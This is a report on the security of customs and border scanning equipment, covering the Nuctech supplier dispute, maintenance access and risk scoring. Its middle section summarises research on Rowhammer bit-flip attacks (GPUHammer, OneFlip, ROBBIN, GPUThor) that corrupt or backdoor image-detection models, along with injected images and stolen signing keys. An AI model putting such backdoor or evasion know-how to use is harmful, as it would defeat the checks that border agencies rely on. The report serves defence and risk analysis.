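The assessment is less consistent about how well agencies control maintenance. It also reports that all the experts believed maintenance always follows the "four-eyes principle", which normally means that two people must be involved in a sensitive task. But its examples are encryption, layers of access and limits on what technicians may do, which are useful safeguards but don't require a second person. The experts were also describing their own administrations, and the assessment uses phrases such as "at least one" instead of giving the number of countries with each problem.

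The group describes no case of a manufacturer abusing its maintenance access. Some member states shared the suspicions about suppliers but agreed that evidence was hard to provide. Evidence would be hard to provide either if no abuse had occurred or if nobody had kept the records that would reveal it.

### The dispute over Nuctech

The European debate is mostly about Nuctech, a Chinese company that makes scanners for airports, ports and borders. HotNews.ro's *Raiduri UE, suspiciuni de spionaj și un ordin secret de la Beijing*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, traces the company to 1997, when the Chinese government brought together Tsinghua University researchers to develop technology to detect smuggled goods. According to the European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* (2026), the company Tsinghua Tongfang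 controls Nuctech. Tsinghua Tongfang is in turn controlled by the China National Nuclear Corporation, which the Chinese government owns through a state agency.

European customs agencies own many Nuctech scanners. The Dutch government told the members of parliament Michon-Derkzen, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) in April 2024 that Nuctech had made more than 80 of Dutch customs' roughly 120 scanners. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that Nuctech made 12 of Belgian customs' 23 scanners. HotNews.ro repeats Nuctech's claim to have over 90 percent of the European market, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the claim covers only some types of equipment.

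Lithuania blocked Chinese scanning equipment on national security grounds in February 2021. The NIS Cooperation Group describes a warning from an intelligence agency that foreign investment could lead to political influence and the loss of control over the country's infrastructure. The detailed reasons were secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Lithuania had found anything wrong with the scanners themselves.

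In early 2021, a Belgian customs spokesperson said there had "so far been no reason to be worried" about the agency's Chinese scanners, according to The Brussels Times' *Concern grows over Chinese scanners used by Belgian Customs*. The finance minister gave similar assurances, saying that the scanners were stand-alone and that no transmitters had been found in them. In September 2021, however, the Belgian security service sent the finance ministry a confidential profile of Nuctech, and the government's position hardened.

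In March 2022 the Belgian government invited only two suppliers to bid for at least five mobile scanners, and Nuctech was not one of them. The contract went to Rapiscan Systems, a company registered in England. Nuctech's Polish subsidiary asked the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, for an emergency suspension of the decision, but the court refused on 31 May 2023.

TenderWolf's *12 Nuctech customs scanners have been running for years*, a summary of the ruling for bidders on public contracts, gives the court's reasons. Belgium's continued use of 12 stand-alone Nuctech machines did not undermine its case, because it planned to connect the new scanners to a wider finance ministry network. The court read the confidential profile and found that it supported the government's concerns, which included Nuctech's origins at Tsinghua University, its state ownership and a 2017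 Chinese law that obliges companies to take part in intelligence work. The subsidiary's Polish registration made little or no difference, and its written application had not mentioned its Chinese ties.

The judges decided on a first look whether to suspend a purchase, and TenderWolf points out that they did not test the profile's claims in depth. They accepted that the government could treat Nuctech as a security risk, but they did not find that Nuctech had spied on anyone.

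Dutch customs looked at the same supplier and kept its scanners. A 2022 study led by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found no danger to national security as long as customs kept the scanners' network separate from its own, and recommended looking again if this changed. The government told Rajkowski, Gündoğan and colleagues (2023) that customs was working on algorithms to make its checks more effective, and that these might need a link between the two networks. It did not say whether the algorithms would be trained models, but an AI model that analyses scans centrally would need a similar link.

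The government commissioned a second study before allowing any connection. In May 2025, Van Oostenbruggen told parliament that members could read the study's report, but that it had to stay confidential because publishing it could harm state security (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). The public therefore doesn't know whether the researchers considered the connection safe.

### The EU investigates subsidies, not spying

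Later EU action against Nuctech has been about competition. In April 2024 officials inspected the company's premises in Poland and the Netherlands. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* reports that Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspections, but the court refused in August 2024 and a higher court upheld the refusal in March 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation. Based on preliminary findings, it suspects that Chinese grants, tax breaks and cheap loans helped Nuctech offer lower prices, and that this may have discouraged competitors from bidding.

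Robert Bos, an executive at Nuctech's Dutch subsidiary, told the New York Times that the European subsidiaries had received no Chinese subsidies that would let them submit unjustifiably low bids. He said Nuctech was sometimes cheaper than its rivals and sometimes more expensive, and that it saved money by manufacturing in Poland. The company said it had "always operated independently" in a statement carried in Xinhua's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025).

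In May 2026 China's justice ministry barred any organisation or individual from complying with the EU's investigation of Nuctech, which it considered an unlawful attempt to apply EU rules in China. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the ministry complained the EU had demanded excessive information from Chinese entities. A Commission spokesperson replied that such requests were standard and that the rules applied regardless of nationality, according to Adnkronos' *Nuctech sotto la lente Ue*.

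*FSR and Nuctech*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the investigation as still open. Nuctech's European subsidiaries have asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision, and the court heard the case in April 2026.

### Misuse, ownership, law and dependence

There is no confirmed public case of Nuctech, or the Chinese government through Nuctech, misusing a scanner at a European border. The company denies any misuse. Bos told the Associated Press, in an article carried by SecurityWeek, that Nuctech had had no breaches or data leaks in 20 years. He later added that most customers run their own computer systems and that Nuctech doesn't manage their data. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the company routinely collects scans, but a weaker one to worries about maintenance, because a technician with remote access can copy a scan that the company doesn't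 normally store.

Other governments' decisions against Nuctech don't show that it has used its equipment to spy. The Brussels Times' *Belgium excludes Chinese technology from use in customs checks* attributes bans in several Western countries to suspicions that the company collects data on the movement of goods and people. In 2020 Canada blocked a contract to supply equipment for 170 embassies over concerns about data security, HotNews.ro reports. The United States blacklisted Nuctech the same year, but for selling equipment that it said had hindered efforts to stop nuclear smuggling, rather than for spying.

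Nuctech's ownership is well documented, but it shows only that the Chinese government could influence the company. Critics go further and doubt that Chinese law would let Nuctech refuse an order to hand over data. Beijing's order of May 2026 gives their argument some support, because it shows that the government will publicly forbid Chinese companies to cooperate with European authorities. Nuctech's subsidiaries had also argued in court that some of the EU's demands would put the group in conflict with Chinese law. But those demands were for company records, and an order to withhold records from investigators is very different from an order to copy or alter customs scans.

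Depending on a supplier is a risk even if nobody spies. A trade dispute, a bankruptcy or a shortage of parts could leave scanners without repairs, and agencies that can't do the work themselves would have few options. This risk applies to American and British manufacturers too. For stand-alone scanners, dependence seems a stronger reason for concern than espionage. Espionage and sabotage become more serious when scanners are connected to other systems, because the supplier's access could then extend to those systems.

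### Contractors and staff at home

A domestic supplier can also lose track of who works on its equipment. The US cameras that failed in 2024 were on towers that the FAA maintained for CBP. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Green Sends Request to DHS for Information* (2024), an internal source said a CBP review had found dozens of contractors working on the cameras who were not in CBP's system and therefore lacked clearance. CBP also could not confirm that several of them were US citizens, though its policy requires citizenship for access to systems that process sensitive information.

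This allegation comes from one unnamed source, and the announcement contains no accusation that a contractor copied footage or damaged a camera. A worker missing from CBP's records could have passed a check by the FAA or an employer, and citizenship alone is weak evidence of honesty. Still, if the source was right, CBP didn't know who was climbing its towers, and a ban on foreign manufacturers would not have fixed that.

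Customs agencies' own employees can be a risk too. On 14 April 2026 Dutch authorities arrested three customs employees on suspicion of offences including computer intrusion and breach of official secrecy, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Eerste Stand-van-zakenbrief Douane 2026* (2026). The letter does not mention scanners or AI, or report any convictions. The ministry linked the case to organised crime and wants to repeat background checks during employment, including continuous screening for some jobs. Progress has been slow because continuous screening needs a basis in law or in a collective labour agreement.

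### Exclude suppliers, add more or supervise them?

A high-risk supplier is one that authorities judge open to interference by a foreign state or otherwise a security risk. Excluding such a supplier stops it from gaining access to new equipment but does nothing about the machines already in use. Belgium kept its Nuctech scanners while it waited for new ones, and they still needed maintenance.

Exclusion also leaves fewer companies to choose from. The Dutch government told Michon-Derkzen and colleagues that the usual alternatives to Nuctech come from a small number of firms of American and British origin. EU research money has helped European start-ups, but the NIS Cooperation Group found that the market leaders quickly bought them. A country that excludes Nuctech might depend on one of two or three remaining suppliers, which would have less reason to keep prices low or accept strict maintenance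 terms. If the Commission is right that low Chinese prices discouraged competitors, exclusion could eventually bring some of them back, but a customs agency that needs a scanner this year can't wait for that.

The law can also make exclusion difficult. The Dutch government held that it could not exclude an EU-based supplier that met a tender's requirements unless national security was at risk. Countries also disagree about which suppliers to exclude. In *Follow-up questions on the Customs Control Equipment Instrument (CCEI) and Nuctech*, the Dutch MEP Groothuis (2023) complained that Estonia had awarded Nuctech money from an EU fund for customs equipment while Belgium was excluding the company. These differences will matter more as the EU connects its customs systems, because a country that has banned a supplier could still exchange data with equipment that the same supplier maintains in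 a neighbouring country.

Delaying a purchase for a security study can put funding at risk. Dutch customs postponed a tender for five mobile container scanners while the second security study was under way, then withdrew it in 2024. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024) attributes the withdrawal not to the study but to customs wanting more than five scanners. But a new tender had to wait for the study, and the ministry was negotiating with the European Commission because the delay could have forced it to repay an EU subsidy.

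Buying from several manufacturers reduces the chance that one bad update or one bankruptcy stops every scanner. But the agency then has more versions of hardware and software to track, and a flaw in a rarely used version may go unnoticed. Scanners from different makers also save images in different file formats, which makes them harder to connect to a shared viewer or a single AI model. Mixed equipment probably suits a large agency with its own engineers better than a small one that would struggle to maintain even one type.

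Belgium and the Netherlands now check tenders for security risks before they buy. Belga's *Belgium tightens rules around public tenders to avoid foreign spying* describes a mandatory "quick scan" that triggers extra safeguards if a contract could threaten national security. Dutch customs has used a similar tool since 2021 and rejects bidders that fail its information security requirements. In February 2026 the EU published the assessment of detection equipment together with common guidance on supplier risk, the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026).

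Better control of maintenance would reduce the risk from any supplier. An agency could open a remote connection only for an agreed repair, have an official monitor the work, and store the access record where the supplier can't edit it. It could also test each update on one machine before installing it on the rest, and train its own staff to do simple repairs. These measures wouldn't reveal a well-hidden backdoor in software the agency can't inspect, so there is still a case for excluding some suppliers from connected equipment or keeping their scanners stand-alone. The experts consider isolation one of the most effective protections, but they agree that it makes the scanners much less useful for detecting smuggling.

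## Can tampering with hardware or data change what the model decides?

A corrupted update from a supplier could make a scanner miss pistols while it keeps running. An intruder could get a similar result by disturbing the memory that holds a model's parameters, or by replacing the camera's image with a false one before it reaches the model. These attacks go through the infrastructure, but officers see a wrong decision instead of an outage.

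### How one bit can ruin a model

A computer stores each parameter as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. In a common 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent that sets the scale, and 23 give a fraction. The value is:

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) show in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* how much changing one bit can alter a value such as 0.75. Its exponent is 126 and its fraction is 0.5, so the value is 2^−1 × 1.5. Changing the last bit of the exponent makes it 127 and doubles the value to 1.5. Changing the first bit instead makes the exponent 254 and the value about 2.5 × 10^38. Changing a bit in the fraction has much less effect, for example turning 0.75 into 0.875.

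A model multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results. A parameter with 39 digits outweighs everything else in the sum, so the answer no longer depends on the image in any useful way.

Attackers can flip bits in memory with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips hold bits as electrical charge in tightly packed rows. A program that reads one row repeatedly and fast enough can make charge leak in a nearby row until a bit there flips. The program doesn't need permission to read or write the data it damages.

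### GPUHammer

Many image models run on graphics cards, which do many calculations at once. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer on the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested three NVIDIA cards. On the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, they attacked four sections of memory for about 30 hours each and flipped eight bits in total. They flipped none on a laptop card or a data-centre card.

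The team then attacked five well-known image classifiers that stored their parameters in a 16-bit format. Before the attack, the models chose the right label for 57 to 80 percent of test images. Flipping just the first bit of one exponent cut every model's accuracy to 0.12 percent or less, and one fell from 80.26 to 0.02 percent. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible labels would score about 0.1 percent.

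These figures are the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts usually did nearly as much damage. The position of the flipped bit mattered more than the number of attempts. Two other flips landed in the fraction and caused drops of less than a tenth of a percentage point. None of the flips could reach the first exponent bit of a 32-bit parameter, so the damage to models in that format was limited.

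The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, as cloud customers may do when they take turns on it. The card's memory-management software also had to reuse freed memory immediately, so that the attacker could steer the victim's parameters onto a weak spot. Error correction, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single wrong bit, had to be off. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI tasks by 3 to 10 percent. NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

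If a detector at a border mislabelled almost every image, officers would soon think it was broken and stop using it, which would have nearly the same effect as an outage.

### Hidden behaviour from one changed bit

Li and colleagues' attack, OneFlip, is harder to notice because it plants a backdoor that only a chosen pattern in the image triggers. The attacker modestly changes one parameter in the model's last layer, which adds up the evidence for each possible answer. In the researchers' example, the parameter rises from 0.75 to 1.5. The pattern then raises the input to that parameter from 0.1 to 10, and their product, 15, outweighs the evidence for every other answer.

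Li and colleagues report that images with the pattern produced the attacker's chosen answer 99.6 percent of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports that a related attack succeeded 98.9 percent of the time on average against compressed models, which store parameters as small whole numbers. An attacker needs the model's exact parameters and the ability to run code on the machine that hosts it, according to George Mason University (2025), where the OneFlip team works.

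OneFlip looks less reliable in a later test. Hammering usually flips unintended bits too, and Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, counted all the flips on three ordinary memory modules. With a small model, on the module where OneFlip did worst, the pattern worked 67 percent of the time and accuracy on normal images fell from 90 to 64 percent. With a larger model, accuracy fell from 93 percent to between 53 and 75 percent, depending on the module. An agency that tested its model regularly would probably notice these drops.

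Roy and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to show OneFlip at its weakest. Their method first maps the weak spots in a particular module, then plans the backdoor around every bit that will flip. It succeeded about 90 percent of the time on all three modules and kept accuracy above 83 percent.

Much of the success came from the pattern, an attack on the model that needed no access to the computer. The pattern covered about a tenth of each image, and on its own it fooled an unaltered copy of the small model 49 or 62 percent of the time, depending on how the model stored its parameters. The memory faults raised those figures to 90 and 95 percent.

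The altered parameters exist only in the computer's working memory. Reloading the model from disk restores the correct ones, so an auditor who loads a fresh copy will find nothing wrong.

### GPUThor and NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA's advice to switch on error correction worked against the attacks known in 2025. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then described a much more intense form of hammering. On the A6000 it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that rate, several wrong bits sometimes fall in the same small block of data. The card's error correction can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three can cause it to "repair" the block to a wrong value without warning.

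With error correction on, the A6000 had about one error an hour that it could detect but not repair. Each one stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. The researchers also took control of the host computer from an ordinary user account, after about four days of preparation. They tested four models of card, but only the A6000 with error correction on, because the other three were rented and the cloud provider did not offer that setting. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly describes the takeover as working on all four with error correction on.

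For a border agency, the takeover probably matters more than any single damaged parameter. An intruder who controls the host computer can replace the model or alter the images it receives without using Rowhammer again.

NVIDIA published a security notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises the advice as combining error correction with a setting that limits which parts of the host's memory the card can reach, watching for unusual errors and resets, and reviewing who shares each card. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA says the memory setting can block or substantially limit a takeover, but Lin and colleagues achieved one with the setting on, using the only suitable silent error they had found.

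Monitoring can also miss an attack, because the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and silent errors don't trigger the replacement of damaged memory rows that would otherwise alert an administrator. However, the team found no bit flips in the newer GDDR6 cards it tested or in cards with two other types of memory.

### How closely do these experiments match a border site?

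The evidence for memory-fault attacks on AI comes from laboratories. Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, wrote that OneFlip had not yet appeared in real attacks, and TechSpot reported that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer. Both articles predate GPUThor. The cyber-attacks on Argentina, Albania, Costa Rica and Lithuania caused outages, but there are no reports that they altered AI decisions.

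A stand-alone scanner is a poor target for Rowhammer because the attacker must first run a program on the lane's computer, and a technician with an administrator's account could change the model file directly. Rowhammer is more useful to someone with a limited account.

A distant data centre where several customers share a graphics card is much closer to the laboratory set-up. Agencies can avoid most of that risk by paying for a whole card, or for a service that gives each customer a separate part of the card's memory. Lin and colleagues say either arrangement would prevent GPUHammer from tampering with another customer's model. Neither would protect against a malicious program running under the agency's own account.

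Planting a backdoor is harder still. Scanner makers don't usually publish their models' parameters, so an attacker would need to get a copy from an insider or an earlier break-in. The OneFlip and ROBBIN experiments used pictures of everyday objects, animals and traffic signs, not faces or X-rays. OneFlip works by favouring one answer from a fixed list. An X-ray detector that labels objects as "knife" or "pistol" has such a list, but a border face-matching system doesn't, so the attack would need a different design there.

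A smuggler would also struggle to reproduce the pattern. In the experiments, software added it directly to a digital image, but a smuggler would need a real object that produced the same pattern in an X-ray. Even Liu and colleagues' iron shapes worked much less well after small shifts.

### False images between the camera and the model

In a presentation attack, someone wears a mask or holds a photograph up to a camera. The camera works properly and accurately records the mask or photograph. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts a false image after the camera, which requires access to the device, cable or software that carries the image.

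A check that catches presentation attacks by looking for signs such as the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss injected images, which need not contain either. Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, said that good checks can easily recognise a screen, which encourages attackers to bypass the camera instead, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

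The two attacks also have separate testing standards. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers masks and photographs, according to a notice from BSI, the British standards body. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European standards organisation CEN, covers injection. In the method described in slides published by NIST, a laboratory looks for an attack that gets past the product, tries to reproduce it, and then rates it. It also checks that the product still accepts legitimate users, because a product could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

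Commercial testing is recent. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta began offering tests up to Level 3 of the European specification in June 2026, and that an international standard should follow in 2027. ISO lists that standard, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft in *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the standard will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block.

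Rating the attacks that got past a product in testing doesn't measure what share of injected images the product would catch at a real crossing. An agency that buys a tested product should therefore ask the supplier for that figure and for the attacks used to measure it.

The European specification covers remote identity checks, in which people use their own phones or computers and can easily replace the camera's picture. The nearest border example is the CBP One app, which relied on photographs from applicants' own devices, though the published accounts of its audit mention no injected faces. At an airport gate, the agency or an airline owns the camera and its cable, so an attacker would have to open a cabinet or break into the network.

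These standards cover biometric data, not X-rays of luggage or cargo. The RadSec team carried out a similar attack on a scanner console, and a detection model that received the console's false "all-clear" images would be as wrong as the human operator. One defence is for the scanner to attach a digital signature to each new image, along with the time and a scan number so nobody can reuse an old image of an empty trailer. This fails if the intruder controls the part of the scanner that signs the images.

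### Replacing the model file

Digital signatures can also protect the model. Before sending out an update, the developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the model file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the scanner uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature matches the file. If someone has altered the file, the check fails and the scanner can refuse to load it.

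An intruder could try to disable the checking program, but start-up checks make this harder. When the computer switches on, a protected chip or built-in program checks the first software to run. That software then checks the next piece, and so on until the model loads.

A valid signature shows who approved a file, not whether the model works well. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor. An old version with a known weakness also has a genuine signature, so the scanner needs to block reinstallation of it.

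In the worst case, an intruder steals the secret signing key or takes over the system that uses it. The intruder can then sign an altered model, which every scanner that relies on the key will accept and the start-up checks will pass each morning. Once the developer discovers the theft, it must set the scanners to refuse the key, and they may then reject genuine models too until replacements arrive.

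Agencies can reduce this risk by also requiring their own signature, which they add only after testing the update. An intruder would then need keys from two organisations. The agency's tests might still miss a backdoor, but they would catch a model that had become bad at finding pistols.

The table compares three checks for the case where the checking software is intact and the agency has a trustworthy record of the approved model's hash.

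| Tampering | Signature check at start-up | Test images with known answers | Repeated hash check of the parameters in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model file without a valid signature | Detects it | Detects it if ordinary accuracy falls | Detects it |
| Altered model file signed with a stolen key | Misses it | Detects it if ordinary accuracy falls | Detects it only if the approved hash came from a separate, unaltered source |
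| Memory fault that ruins the model | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Memory fault that plants a backdoor | Misses it | Usually misses it | Detects it |
| False image sent to an unaltered model | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it |

Hash checks in memory take computing time, and an attack between two checks could go unnoticed for a while. When a model starts behaving strangely, the natural response is to restart the computer, which would clear a memory fault but also erase the evidence. Technicians who suspect tampering should take the lane out of use and save a copy of the parameters from memory before restarting.

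## How do analysts score these threats?

Analysts estimate how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it would be, then rank the harms so that a border agency can decide what to fix first. The agency has to choose because signing model files, replacing an old scanner and paying an official to watch remote repairs may all come out of the same budget.

### The steps of an assessment

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written mainly for US federal agencies, explains how to score threats. One common approach starts with assets, the things worth protecting. For an X-ray lane, these include the scanner, its computer, the stored images, the link to the booth and the officers who work there.

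Analysts next consider the threat sources, which NIST groups into hostile attacks, human errors, failures of the agency's own equipment, and disasters or failures outside its control. Different sources can have the same result. A server may go offline because of a flood of requests, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

The analysts then look for vulnerabilities, such as an unlocked cabinet or a shared password. Some weaknesses matter only in combination. If the lane's computer has no outside connection, a shared password may be of little use until someone opens the cabinet. Analysts therefore write scenarios that follow an attack from one weakness to the next. They also note conditions that make a threat more or less likely, such as a site's location on a flood plain or a computer's lack of a network connection.

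Analysts estimate likelihood by combining the chance that someone attempts an attack (or that a fault occurs) with the chance that it then causes harm. For floods and worn-out parts, they can use past records. For attacks, they consider what the attackers want, what they can do and whom they tend to target. The estimate also needs a time frame, because an event that is unlikely this month may be likely within ten years.

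Impact is the amount of harm, including harm to people outside the agency, such as travellers and importers. Many analysts multiply impact by likelihood to get the level of risk, although NIST doesn't prescribe a formula. They can also score different kinds of harm separately, which makes sense at a border because a week of queues and a leak of fingerprints are hard to measure on one scale.

An assessment can start with threats or vulnerabilities instead of assets. All three approaches cover the same factors, but the starting point affects what people notice. Analysts who start with a list of machines might never think of a supplier's bankruptcy, so NIST suggests repeating the assessment from a different starting point.

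### Ten incidents and six experts

Chatzis and Stavrou applied these steps to borders in 2022 because they found existing methods too narrow. The method used by Frontex, the EU's border agency, focused on migration, while ENISA's list of cyber threats left out basic border problems such as hidden goods.

The analysts began with their ten incidents from 2015 to 2020, then interviewed six experts for about two hours each. Three were border guards from an airport, a seaport and a land crossing. The others were a land surveillance officer, a coast guard officer and a drone specialist.

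The result was a list of seven kinds of attacker: insiders, irregular travellers, nation states, criminals, cyber-criminals, terrorists and activists. They often work together. A smuggler with no computer skills can hire a hacker or bribe an officer, so analysts who judge each attacker alone will underestimate what some of them can do.

Chatzis and Stavrou also sorted threats into five classes: natural and social events, failures by outside companies, breakdowns of the agency's own systems, human error, and malicious acts. Malicious acts include physical attacks, cyber-attacks, and abuse of authority by staff.

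Chatzis and Stavrou use a surveillance drone as their worked example. Its software is out of date, its operators lack specialised training, and nobody watches the storage room around the clock. Drug traffickers are active in the area and would benefit from disabling the drone. Chatzis and Stavrou rate the threat's likelihood and severity as high, then recommend regular updates, training, a secure cupboard and written security policies.

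The remedies are sensible, but the rating is hard to check. Chatzis and Stavrou don't specify what "high" means in this example or what period the rating covers. They also give a single rating to two different threats, an untrained operator and a criminal who attacks the drone, though an agency could have good reason to expect only one of them.

Analysts can't derive the missing probabilities from the ten incidents. Four are only loosely connected to border control, since they involved the International Maritime Organization, the airline easyJet, Asian telephone companies and a biometric database used by banks, police and defence firms. Chatzis and Stavrou acknowledge that they had to judge for themselves which cases counted, because they found so few.

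Six experts also can't represent every kind of border post, and there was only one for each job. They later reviewed the findings and accepted them unanimously with minor changes. Their agreement shows that Chatzis and Stavrou had understood them, but it isn't an independent test of the findings. The study works better as a checklist than as a measurement. One expert said it was the first time they had seen all the threats in one place.

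### The EU's 13 scenarios

The EU's assessment of detection equipment, dated 30 January 2026, was much broader. The NIS Cooperation Group worked on it with national experts who advise on the EU's fund for customs equipment and with a committee on aviation security. It considered equipment at airports, seaports, land crossings and postal centres.

National experts first identified the 13 risks they considered most relevant and serious. They then assigned each risk a category for impact and another for likelihood, and explained their choices. Finally, delegates from the Cooperation Group discussed the results at a workshop and in follow-up meetings, and agreed on conclusions.

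To judge impact, the experts considered the value of the people, data and equipment at stake, and spillover, meaning harm to others, such as police whose investigation depends on a customs scan. They ranked the risks by impact multiplied by likelihood. They published the ranking without the scores, so readers can't tell whether the top risk scored much higher than the second.

| Rank | Scenario | Type | Main considerations |
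|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on one or a few manufacturers | Other | Substantial impact; the small market makes it more likely |
| 2 | Misuse of authorised access during installation or maintenance | Malicious act | Technicians have a legitimate way in |
| 3 | Malware | Malicious act | Substantial impact; infection by USB stick is realistic |
| 4 | Technical failure of the equipment | System failure | Complex machines break down, and repairs may depend on one company |
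| 5 | Unauthorised digital access through the equipment | Malicious act | Substantial impact, but less likely with stand-alone equipment |
| 6 | Surveillance of sites and systems | Malicious act | Known cases, but experts trust the existing safeguards |
| 7 | Unauthorised physical access | Malicious act | Same impact as maintenance access, but much less likely |
| 8 | Lack of access control | Other | Substantial impact; more likely at ports |
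| 9 | Natural events | Natural phenomenon | Few incidents, mainly heavy rain and extreme temperatures |
| 10 | Denial of service | Malicious act | Manual inspection limits the harm; closed networks are hard to overload |
| 11 | Many versions of hardware and software | Other | Unpredictable performance and hidden flaws |
| 12 | Failure of a connected network | System failure | Most customs scanners are stand-alone, and staff can disconnect the others |
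| 13 | Mistakes by untrained staff | Human error | Moderate impact; training makes it unlikely |

Only six of the 13 risks are malicious acts. The highest-ranked risk is dependence on a few manufacturers, which is a condition rather than an event. The experts said that it increased the likelihood and impact of every other risk. A breakdown, for example, is worse when only one company can repair it. Maintenance access similarly makes malware and technical failures more likely. The top four risks are therefore closely linked, and an agency that learned to do its own repairs could reduce several of them at once.

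The experts considered surveillance relatively unlikely because of existing safeguards such as cameras and firewalls. This ranking is surprising because they knew that criminal groups had watched customs premises, and that in two cases intruders had got in to recover drugs seized by customs.

Denial of service ranks only tenth, even though the group defined it broadly to include sabotage and ransomware. The experts did not expect it to be catastrophic, because officers can inspect goods by hand or send trucks to another lane. The 67-day outage in Costa Rica hit the customs platform, not the scanners, so it doesn't contradict this ranking. An assessment of central customs systems could produce a very different ranking.

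The conclusions include unauthorised digital access among the highest risks but omit technical failure, even though it ranks one place higher. The group may have wanted to draw attention to deliberate attacks, but it doesn't explain the omission.

### Where is the AI?

The group recognised that detection equipment uses AI to find objects and anomalies, and it included airport software that automatically detects prohibited items. But it left AI-specific risks for a possible separate assessment by dedicated experts.

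The ranking therefore covers many ways to attack the equipment around a model, but not the chance that a carefully packed suitcase will fool the model. This roughly matches the distinction between infrastructure attacks and model attacks. Some cases could fall between the two assessments. If a technician replaced a model file, for example, the attack would fit the maintenance scenario, but experts in detection equipment may not know how to judge its effect on the model's decisions.

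The group did not commit to a second assessment. The European Commission published the first one in February 2026 with a supplier toolbox and an assessment of connected and automated vehicles, but with nothing devoted to AI in detection equipment.

### Why most of the likelihoods were low

The experts rated the vast majority of the risks as unlikely. They had little objective evidence of past attacks, so they based their estimates mainly on the safeguards already in place. One of the most effective safeguards was keeping equipment stand-alone, which most customs administrations still did.

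This reasoning has a weak point, because almost all customs administrations allow remote maintenance, which requires a network connection. A scanner isolated from other customs systems may still be linked to its manufacturer. If technicians open that link only for an agreed repair, the scanner is exposed for a few hours a year. If the link is always open, the scanner isn't really stand-alone, and a low likelihood score based on isolation is too optimistic.

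Connecting scanners also raises the impact of an attack. Malware can destroy the images on an isolated scanner, but if the scanner is connected, it might also reach other lanes or the records that customs officers share with police. The experts expected the impact to increase significantly as customs equipment becomes interconnected, especially with the EU's planned Customs Data Hub, which would combine data from across the customs union.

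Large airports have already connected much of their equipment, so the published ranking combines two different situations. It may not fit either a customs post with one isolated scanner or an airport with dozens of connected ones.

### An invented example: malware on two scanners

Suppose an agency scores the risk of malware over the next year on two scanners, one stand-alone and one connected to the national customs network. It rates impact and likelihood from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). All the numbers in this example are invented.

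| | Stand-alone scanner | Connected scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3: one lane loses its images for a week | 5: malware spreads to other lanes and shared records |
| Likelihood | 2: someone has to bring in the malware, perhaps on a USB stick | 3: malware could also arrive over the network |
| Score | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 3 = 15 |

The connected scanner would score higher even if the network did not make infection more likely, because an impact of 5 multiplied by a likelihood of 2 gives 10. A good firewall might therefore remove only part of the extra risk. The agency could also reduce the impact, for example by preventing the scanner from altering shared records.

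### An invented example: twenty lanes and one server

A single score can hide the difference between many small failures and one large one. Suppose a port has 20 scanning lanes, each out of service 1 percent of the time. The lanes might fail independently, or they might fail only when a server they all share goes down.

On average, 0.2 lanes are out of service in both designs, because 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If each lane-hour lost costs the same amount, the expected loss is also the same. But the chance of losing every lane at once is very different:

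Separate lanes: 0.01^20 = 10^−40

Shared server: 0.01, or 1 percent

| At any given moment | Separate lanes | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lanes out of service | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one lane is out | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more are out | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 are out | Practically zero | 1% |

The separate lanes are more of a nuisance from day to day, since at least one is out nearly a fifth of the time, but officers can usually send its trucks to the other 19. With the shared server, all 20 lanes work 99 percent of the time, but the port can't scan anything for about 88 hours a year. Those hours are probably more disruptive than the same number of lane-hours spread over the year, because no working lane can take the traffic. Stopping all 20 lanes would also be much more useful to a smuggler than stopping one.

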